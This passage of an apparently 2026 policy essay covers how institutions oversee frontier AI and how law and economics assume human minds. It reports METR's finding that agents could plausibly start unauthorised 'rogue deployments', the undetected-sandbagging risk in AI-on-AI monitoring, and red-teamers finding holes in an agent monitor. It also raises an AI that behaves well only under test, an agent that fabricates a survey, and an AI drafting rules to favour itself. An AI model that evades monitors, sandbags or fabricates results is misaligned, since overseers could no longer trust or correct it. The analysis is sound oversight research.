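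McCandlish's reason has some merit, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would make the pacing problem worse. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a government inspector bound to secrecy could see it without passing it on.

Even with redactions, METR's access revealed information that outsiders would otherwise have missed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

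METR had found a similar gap in that report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its best guess, in a review published on 20 October, was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

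METR's May review was also critical. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. It had counted one blank answer in the survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research. In both reviews, METR was reassured mostly by what the models couldn't do, and it will lose that reassurance as they improve.

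These criticisms count against the idea that METR says whatever Anthropic wants. But METR admits to softening its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their best internal models. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to stop. Any of the four companies could have dropped out before publication without anyone finding out. METR needs the companies' goodwill to be given access again, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

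### What a share sale brings out

The US Securities Act of 1933 has made companies disclose some of the same information without an evaluator. A company that sells shares to the public must first file a document describing the risks a reasonable investor would want to know about. If the document is misleading on an important point, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that arranged the sale. The company may have to pay even for an honest mistake.

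Anthropic warned in such a filing that it might soon reach its threshold of doubled progress, and was considerably franker there than in its public report in August. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the filing came later and the company was speeding up. Lawyers also encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, because investors can't easily sue over a danger they were warned about. The filing is therefore better evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously than that the threshold was close.

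Securities law protects investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to other people only if that danger could cost the company money. A developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to file disclosures. Still, the disclosure duty supports the view that existing institutions can adapt, because courts and lawyers can enforce it without knowing how a language model works.

### Governments' own testers

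The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do advanced testing itself. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models worked without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders and mistakenly given the models extra access.

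But the institute depends on the developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, and that no company has to act on what such testers find.

Staff at the American equivalent, which is part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to sources quoted in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The public has less reason to trust test results if politicians can influence them. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, for example, an independent testing centre could have told the public whether the flaw that alarmed the Commerce Department was serious.

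Few people can test frontier AI, and the companies developing it want to hire them too. METR's study of one question at one company took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Repeating that every quarter at six companies would take roughly fourteen full-time staff, whom even a small agency could pay but would have to compete with developers to hire. Money for testing is also unevenly spread. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times Kornbluh's figure for the American testing centre's yearly budget. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

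### Whether a weaker supervisor can guide a stronger system

Even with more staff and better access, overseers would still have the problem of understanding what developers build. Researchers study this problem by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They train the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones, and then test it.

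Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the questions right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent if trained on correct answers. If the strong model instead trains on the weak model's answers and gets 75 per cent, it has recovered half the gap. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor, so a strong model evidently does more than copy its supervisor's mistakes.

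The 97 per cent that Anthropic's AI agents recovered in April 2026 would be a score of about 89 on the scale above, and the human researchers' 23 per cent would be about 67. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared findings on a forum. Their work took five days and cost $18,000, according to Tokenfeed's *claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*.

*Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on a new mathematics task but only 47 per cent on a code-review task. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had released to customers, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. The agents may have fitted their method to quirks of the smaller models they used to develop it.

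Even if a method transferred perfectly, overseers couldn't confirm that it had. Anthropic could score the agents because it already knew the right answers. Nobody knows the answers to questions beyond human ability, so an overseer couldn't tell a method that recovers 97 per cent of the gap from one that recovers 23 per cent.

In another approach, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the models argued about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. They could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so they had some facts they could trust.

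The advantage may not last as the gap in ability grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger AI system. They set the gap between the two at a level where the better of two chess players would win about ten games out of eleven. The overseer won 52 per cent of debates, but found flaws that the stronger system had hidden in code only about 10 per cent of the time. Finding hidden flaws is closer than debating to what an inspector at a frontier developer would have to do.

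### People who approve automated decisions

Laws often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Polish rights group Panoptykon. Some clerks surely agreed with the program, while others had little time to think about each case or feared trouble with their managers.

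Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experts too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 45 per cent.

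The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. Green warned that requiring it can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting officials blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. Companies must design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. The evidence from Poland and the radiologists suggests that a company could formally meet all these requirements while its reviewers approved nearly everything.

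Regulators could ask companies to prove that their reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many the screeners notice. An employer could likewise slip known bad recommendations into its hiring system and report how many the reviewers reject. This test works only for mistakes somebody knows how to recognise, so it suits a hiring tool better than a model whose work nobody at the company can fully follow.

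### When AI checks AI

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, because people can't read everything the models produce. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's account of checking whether Opus 4.6 was "sandbagging", or deliberately doing poor work. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored transcripts of Opus 4.6's work for warning signs. Researchers then looked at the sampled transcripts that Sonnet had marked as suspicious and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

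The weak point is the transcripts that Sonnet passed, which this review didn't cover. A second AI checker could read those, but then somebody would have to check the second checker. Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 10 of every 100 bad transcripts and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1 will get past both. But all 10 may get past both if the models learned from the same data and miss the same kinds of transcripts.

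For now, people can still end this regress by attacking the checkers themselves. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's system in March. It is encouraging that two people could find the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system in three weeks, but a capable agent might have found them first.

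The regress matters less when work is much easier to check than to do, as it often is. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer. The strongest example is machine-checked proof, in which an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a simple program, the checker, tests every step. The checker will reject a wrong step even in a proof a million lines long, however brilliant or dishonest the system that wrote it. People have to trust only the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine.

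The same method works for software. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years of skilled labour, but AI has since made such proofs far less laborious. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries and fixed bugs in some of them.

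A proof covers only what its specification describes. One proof from Anthropic shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets even when the programs running on them were correct.

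An inspector at a frontier developer could demand a proof that the barriers isolating a test network have no known kind of security gap, but not a proof that the model inside won't deceive its users, because nobody has defined deception in terms a proof checker could use.

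## What law assumes about human minds

To win a fraud case, a victim must usually show that someone made a false statement and either knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Judges can infer what a person knew from letters, habits and what most people in the same position would have known. Few of these clues help when an AI agent invents a sales figure.

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to take on three legal roles designed for people. They become subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with a rule or break it, whatever their legal status. They use law when they negotiate contracts or prepare lawsuits. They also make and enforce law when they draft statutes and judgments or decide whom to fine. Each role tests different legal doctrines, and today's AI strains only some of those doctrines.

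### Doctrines that today's AI already strains

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Someone who takes the wrong coat by mistake isn't a thief, because theft requires an intention to keep another person's property. When an AI agent takes money that doesn't belong to its user, a court may find that nobody had that intention. The developer didn't know about it, the user didn't ask for it, and prosecutors can't charge the agent.

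In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake, although nobody at B2C2 was watching at the time. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known and intended, and ruled for B2C2. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules written by one person, but nobody writes a language model's decisions in advance, so a court has no programmer's knowledge or intent to examine.

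A law that describes an AI's conduct instead of its mental state can still depend on intent. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Theft by a human requires intent, so somebody still has to decide what counts as intent in a machine. One possible test for an agent that took money is to run it again with one fact changed, so that the money no longer helps with its task. If the agent then doesn't take the money, the original taking was a means to an end, which is close to what lawyers call intent. The test needs complete records and an unaltered copy of the agent.

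Agency law is under similar strain. It holds employers responsible for much of what their employees do on the job. An employer gives instructions and can notice when an employee departs from them. The employee sometimes has to ask when instructions are unclear, and can delegate work only within limits. People who use AI agents may be unable to supervise them like this. If an agent takes 20,000 actions overnight, checking each one for ten seconds would take its user more than 55 hours.

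Agency law also has a technical gap, because a principal answers for an agent's wrongs but American law doesn't recognise software as a legal agent that can commit one. Courts have mostly filled the gap by treating AI as the user's tool. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

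In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) suggests that legislators could write this approach into law. An AI system in a limited field such as trading or logistics could act for people but never in its own name, so that a person or company would always be liable. Developers could also borrow from agency law and build AI agents that stop and ask when their instructions are unclear.

### Doctrines that more capable AI would strain

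Negligence law measures care by what a reasonable person would have done. That standard allows for human limits, since nobody can foresee everything. Courts can still apply it to the people and companies that build or use AI, but this becomes harder when AI foresees dangers that people miss. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners careless for not supplying radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few owners supplied them at the time. By the same reasoning, a court could one day find a hospital careless for relying on a doctor who works without AI.

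Kolt mentions proposals for a separate "reasonable robot" standard, which would judge machines against other machines. The problem is deciding which ones, because if systems are compared with the best model on the market, one that counted as careful in January could count as careless by June without having changed.

Punishment assumes an offender who can suffer. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that to understand the law, one should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. Governments could switch off an offending AI agent, confiscate its assets or modify it. But Kolt cautions that developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to switch off a system more capable than themselves, and the threat of punishment may not change what the system does.

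For now, a court can fine the company instead, and the company can retrain the model. Deterrence still works indirectly, except on agents that no company controls. For more capable AI, Kolt turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many people obey rules because they accept them as standards, whether or not anyone is watching. An AI system trained to do the same wouldn't need the threat of punishment, but its developers would have to tell it apart from one that obeys only when it detects a test.

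### Judges who give reasons

A court is normally expected to tell the losing side why it lost. The reasons let a higher court check the decision, and they partly make up for the public not being able to watch every official at work. The practice assumes that judges reason in steps a lawyer can follow.

Some American federal judges already use AI in their work. A survey was sent to 502 of them, and 112 replied (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Of those who replied, 61.6 per cent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 per cent did so daily (Practice Source, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*).

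Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) tested how AI would decide a case by itself. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 federal judges and 91 law students. The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Each participant received a precedent that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

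When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it 25 times out of 25 for the sympathetic defendant and 24 times for the unsympathetic one. The judges always upheld it for the unsympathetic defendant, but only about 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic one. The students decided much as GPT-4o did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a judge's reasons can make sense to a lawyer and still leave out something that influenced the decision.

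The experiment has limits. Dividing 31 judges among four versions leaves very small groups. A judge could also argue that remorse has some bearing on guilt. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it.

A second experiment used a more ordinary dispute and a better model. A passenger injured in a car crash had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Some participants had to follow a firm rule, the law of the place of the accident. Others had a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gave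 the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

That gap may exaggerate the judges' mistakes. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and Posner and Saran think the looser standard left room for another answer. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31 per cent of cases when the law called for it in 46 per cent. The Kansas Supreme Court also rejected the cap, striking it down in 2019, after the experiment. An AI judge that always applies the rule as written protects people from a judge's prejudices, but it can't depart from the rule to avoid an unjust result.

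Jonathan Choi reached a much less favourable conclusion about AI judges. Choi had an AI model reword each of five contract disputes about 2,000 times and found that the wording of the question could change the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes these experiments, reaches a similar conclusion from 138 insurance scenarios, and warns judges about relying on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time.

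Posner and Saran reply that GPT-5 still followed the law every time when they told it that it was in an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy. But a couple of changes to the prompt are a weak test compared with 2,000 changes. The two sets of results are compatible if AI is reliable when the law gives a clear answer and unreliable when the meaning of a word is in doubt. In many disputes that reach a court, the meaning of a word is in doubt. Results also depend heavily on the model, as GPT-4.1 followed the law in only half its runs of the car crash case. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so someone should repeat Choi's test on those.

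A correct result also needs good reasons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and got 72 per cent of the facts right on average, but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. The examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

A lawyer who reads today's AI judgments carefully can catch such errors, but couldn't if AI began to reason in ways no lawyer could follow. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as human officials must. An appeal court could then overturn any decision whose reasons it couldn't follow, though some of those decisions would have been correct.

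### Rules that people can know in advance

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that rules nobody can know, understand or obey are not law. Kolt applies this to lawmaking AI, which could change rules faster than people can learn them, justify them in terms people can't understand, or demand precautions beyond human ability. Rules that AI adjusts to each person and moment would amount to arbitrary power, because nobody could look them up beforehand.

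AI already drafts some law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. This barely strained the principle, because elected councillors voted on a text that anyone could read. A government would break the principle only if it let AI change rules continuously.

Rules can't usefully change faster than the people who must follow them can learn them. A frontier developer can use its own models to read a new safety standard on the day it appears, so a regulator could revise such standards often. A shopkeeper couldn't keep up with a tax code that changed as often. It is therefore safer for governments to speed up rule changes for AI developers than for everyone else.

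Stable rules can also become oppressive if enforcement improves too much. Suppose a driver briefly exceeds the speed limit three times a day and the fine is $100. If police catch one offence in a thousand, the driver pays about $110 a year. If AI checks every traffic camera and catches every offence, the driver pays $109,500. Legislators would have to cut the fine to ten cents to keep the average yearly total the same.

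Kolt worries more about the political effects of such "perfect enforcement". People have often changed unjust laws by openly breaking them or challenging them in court, and an AI enforcer could stop such efforts before they gained support. Whoever controlled the enforcer could also decide whom to spare. Legislators could guard against these risks by limiting which offences AI may detect and leaving the decision to prosecute to a person.

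### Rules that need no guilty mind

Many rules apply the same way whether a person or a machine acts, as long as a court can reach someone with money. A company that promises delivery on Friday and delivers on Monday has broken its contract, even if a program caused the delay. In the United States, software can form a binding contract for its user under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Chesterman points out that this did not require making the software a legal person. Taxes are due regardless of the taxpayer's state of mind.

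### Legal personhood for AI

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, and so do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for granting legal personhood. The instrumental reason is convenience. A company, for example, can own a building and be sued without anyone naming all its shareholders. The inherent reason is that the person matters morally, as human beings do. Chesterman finds neither reason sufficient for today's AI. No AI system has been shown to be conscious, and personhood could make accountability worse. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could argue that the car should compensate the people it injures, which is "an empty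 formality" if the car owns nothing.

A legislature could require every AI with legal personhood to have money or insurance. Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement, which some scholars have proposed as a model for AI. A slave could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and the slave's owner could lose no more than the fund held, much as a limited company protects its shareholders. Courts can ignore a company's separate status when its owners use it for fraud, and they would need the same power over AI.

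Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for giving AI the right to hold property and make contracts. They argue that if AI systems could trade with people, they would have more reason to cooperate. Kolt answers that companies have used their legal status to gain influence over the law, sometimes against the public interest, and that AI could do the same.

### Stricter liability for developers

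The opposite reform keeps all responsibility with people and companies. Chesterman would impose strict duties of oversight, ensure that money is available to pay for harm and require developers to keep AI actions traceable. Porcaro goes further and proposes treating advanced AI like dynamite. Under that rule, called strict liability, a court could hold a developer responsible for harm without asking what it knew or how careful it had been.

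Strict liability can be unfair to a developer whose customer misused the product, and it could keep small companies out of the market.

### AI that obeys the law

A third group of reformers would change the AI instead of the rules about who pays. Kolt and colleagues call this legal alignment. Developers would train AI to follow the legal rules that would apply to a person doing the same work, even where those rules don't bind the AI. They could also teach AI to interpret unclear instructions the way judges interpret statutes, and borrow legal designs such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. The approach is attractive because elected legislatures made these rules, whereas companies write most of the principles that guide AI today.

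Developers would first have to choose which law the AI obeys. An agent might have a user in Japan, servers in Texas and a customer in Germany, and the same advertisement could be legal in one of those places and illegal in another. Developers would also have to decide how certain they must be that the AI will comply. In some tests, telling an agent to obey the law made it more likely to do so, according to Kolt. But the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 didn't include obeying the law among its absolute limits. Amodei has said that the constitutions of all AI models could in principle have a required section that overrides the rest.

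AI may also help write the law it is supposed to obey, which is a harder problem. Five Anthropic employees and several Claude models wrote Claude's constitution. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules because they would make its own transactions easier. If the same company's model drafts a statute and later helps a judge interpret it, any bias in the model can affect both the text and the ruling. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, and legislatures could require that people write the rules on AI's powers. That protection would weaken if those people came to rely on AI to explain the rules to them.

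### An invented survey

Kolt describes a founder who hires no staff and has AI agents do the market research, build the prototype and prepare the pitch to investors. Suppose the research agent reports that 62 per cent of 2,000 people surveyed would buy the product, but it never surveyed anyone. The founder believes the figure and puts it in the pitch, so nobody has chosen to deceive the investor who then puts $400,000 into the company. The company spends the money and fails.

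| Approach | Who owes the investor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The company, and the founder if a careful founder would have checked | The company has no money, and the founder may have been careful |
| Legal personhood | The agent | It can pay only what is in its fund |
| Strict liability for developers | The developer of the agent | The founder has less reason to check the agent's work |
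| Legal alignment | Nobody, if the agent refuses to invent a survey | If it invents one anyway, the investor is back under existing law |

Under existing law, a fraud claim against the founder would probably fail because the founder believed the figure. The investor could cancel the deal, since a false statement can justify that even if it was made honestly, but the company has no money to repay the investor. If the law made the agent a legal person with a $50,000 fund and released everyone else from liability, the investor would recover an eighth of the loss.

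Under strict liability, the developer would compensate the investor in full if it had the money. If one pitch in 10,000 caused such a loss, the developer would pay an average of $40 a pitch, which it could add to the price. The developer would also have a reason to train agents not to invent surveys, because halving the number of false pitches would save it an average of $20 a pitch. Stricter liability and legal alignment therefore work better together than either alone, and Kolt and colleagues themselves say that alignment can't replace liability. A court could still make the founder share the cost if the founder had ignored obvious signs that the survey was false.

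Somebody also has to discover that the survey never took place. This investor could ask for the data. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines an AI system that has all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". It might exploit the rules in ways that people couldn't understand, and its victims might never learn that they had a reason to sue.

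## What economic institutions assume about human minds

Economic rules also depend on what people can and can't do. Governments tax wages because most people can sell work that somebody wants to buy. Company law assumes that directors make the decisions they answer for. Antitrust law targets agreements between rivals because rivals have usually needed one to keep prices high. Stock exchanges expect people to notice when trading goes wrong. Automated pricing and trading have already had measurable effects, but the effects of AI on wages, tax revenue and boardrooms are still mostly projections.

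### Wages as a source of income and tax

Most households live on wages, and governments have tied social insurance to wages too. An American normally needs ten years of paid work to qualify for a Social Security pension, so someone who never found a first job would miss out on the pension as well as the wage. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in 36 per cent of the total and individual income taxes another 49 per cent, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

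Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the government collects 18 per cent of national income from labour and 6 per cent from capital, or 24 per cent in all. If the workers' share falls to 40 per cent, it collects 12 per cent from labour and 9 per cent from capital, or 21 per cent in all. The economy would have to grow by about 14 per cent to keep revenue the same.

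Nobody has yet measured a fall of that size. Labour's share of income had been declining for decades before language models existed, and in January Korinek and Lockwood thought it was still unclear whether AI had caused the recent weak job figures.

Even if revenue stays level, it may not be enough, because people want more health care and education as they get richer. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model this for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services, and each of these tasks initially becomes 20 per cent cheaper. The economy grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow as much as people want, by 11.3 per cent, the government's deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of the economy. If the government freezes services instead, the deficit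 falls by 1.5 per cent. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit.

This scenario is mild, since wages rise and everyone who loses a task finds another. But if foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can rise even when the government freezes services, because much of the income goes to people it can't tax.

### Taxes on consumption and on AI

A government can't solve the problem by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of output:

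*s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the limit is 46 per cent of output. It falls to 33 per cent when labour's share is 40 per cent, and to less than 10 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent. Reaching that last limit would take a tax rate of 95 per cent.

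Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing what people spend. The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its current taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription but exempt the same chatbot in a factory, because taxing the tools businesses use discourages investment. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power for the same reason, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and this advice would suit an AI company, though it also follows from a standard result in tax theory.

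They then consider a later economy in which AI systems own capital and use most of it to build more AI. A consumption tax would miss this activity, so they would tax the capital directly, choosing how much to take each year as a forester chooses how many trees to cut. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. AI capital that grows by 20 per cent a year before the tax would still grow by about 15 per cent after it.

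In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) responds to an earlier draft of their paper and argues that moving to consumption taxes would be fairly easy. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and American income tax exempts many kinds of saving. The final paper accepts much of this. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers, and doubts that a basic income would be enough for them. He suggests using the tax system to subsidise work that people find meaningful but that pays little. Korinek and Lockwood answer that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits people overlook, such as friendships or political stability.

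Weinzierl's best objection is to the 4 per cent tax on AI capital, which depends on a state that can still collect it. He asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports a more practical objection from some scholars, who think robot taxes would be hard to define and administer. A tax inspector would have to decide, for instance, whether a dishwasher is a robot. The survey also describes a proposal for AI companies to pay tax in shares, which would make the public a part-owner.

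### Who owns the AI

Public ownership matters because capital is much less evenly spread than wages. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households held about 2.5 per cent of household wealth in 2024, and the richest tenth held about two thirds. If the poorer half earns a quarter of all wages and 2.5 per cent of capital income, it gets 16 per cent of national income when labour's share is 60 per cent, and 11.5 per cent when labour's share falls to 40 per cent. The economy would then have to grow by 39 per cent to leave these households as well off as before, compared with 14 per cent for the government in the earlier example.

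A public fund that buys shares in AI companies would work as insurance. It would earn little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if AI took over most work, which is when the government would need the money. The fund would have to buy before the shares became expensive.

AI could also concentrate ownership by letting companies grow larger. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that many limits on a company's size are human. Managers can't pass on everything they know, and unsupervised staff may shirk. AI agents can share what they learn almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not to shirk. In an earlier model by Koh and two co-authors, when running varied businesses together becomes cheaper, a few companies that operate in many industries suddenly replace many specialised ones. But Hadfield and Koh caution that a large company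 doesn't necessarily have the power to overcharge its customers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a much worse outcome, which he presents as an unlikely extreme. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies take over much of the energy and logistics industries and partner with the security services. They can then punish a country by cutting off the AI it depends on, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He also expects the people who control this economy to see no reason to pay everyone else a basic income.

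Carvalho acknowledges that this kind of concentration depends on the leading companies being hard to catch. If rivals can copy the best models cheaply, no company can cut anyone off for long. His main remedy is competition policy, which has been slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't order remedies until September 2025.

### When following the model is the safe choice

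Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being. Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Boards responded by paying investment banks for written opinions that a price was fair. These opinions always helped to protect the directors and sometimes improved the decision.

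Advice from an AI model could come to serve the same purpose. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on an expert chosen with reasonable care. The statute describes that expert as a "person", so it is unclear whether the protection covers advice straight from an AI system, though it probably covers a report that an employee wrote with AI.

Suppose a director thinks the model is wrong about a merger. If she overrules it and is mistaken, shareholders will ask why she ignored the best available analysis, and her career suffers, say, 10 units of damage. If she follows it and it is wrong, she shares the blame with everyone who used it, and her career suffers only 2 units. To protect herself, she should overrule the model only if she is more than 83 per cent sure it is wrong. If both mistakes would cost the company the same, the shareholders would want her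 to overrule it whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure.

Letting the model decide may sometimes be better for the company too. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule for ordering the people and machines that review a decision, in which the last word goes to the reviewer that corrects the most errors for each new one it introduces. Suppose 20 per cent of draft decisions are wrong. A manager fixes half of the wrong ones but spoils 5 per cent of the right ones, while an AI system fixes 60 per cent and spoils 2 per cent. If both review every draft and the manager decides last, 9.3 per cent of final decisions are wrong, compared with 7.3 per cent if the AI decides last. A law that gives people the final say would therefore lead to two extra mistakes per hundred decisions at this company, which may be acceptable in return for having someone to hold responsible.

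Central banks rely on committees as well as on individual responsibility. Nine people vote on the Bank of England's interest rate, and they have to defend their decisions before Parliament. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If they all follow one AI model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the committee's accuracy falls to 70 per cent even though each member's has risen, because nobody is left to outvote the model's mistakes.

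In practice, central bank committee members don't think independently, because they read the same staff forecasts. In 2021 the main central banks all expected the rise in inflation to be brief, and British inflation reached 11.1 per cent the following year. A shared AI model could spread such an error across countries, but it could also make shared errors less common if it forecast better than the staff do.

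The best evidence that people defer to machines comes from lower-level workers, such as the clerks in Polish job centres who hardly ever overruled a program. Directors have more time and authority, but they also have more to lose. A board or committee could ask its members to write down their own judgement before they see the model's. Courts could demand the same quality of reasons from directors who follow a model as from those who overrule it. If the director in the merger example faced equal blame for wrongly following the model and wrongly overruling it, she could overrule it whenever she thought it more likely wrong than right.

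### Prices that rise without an agreement

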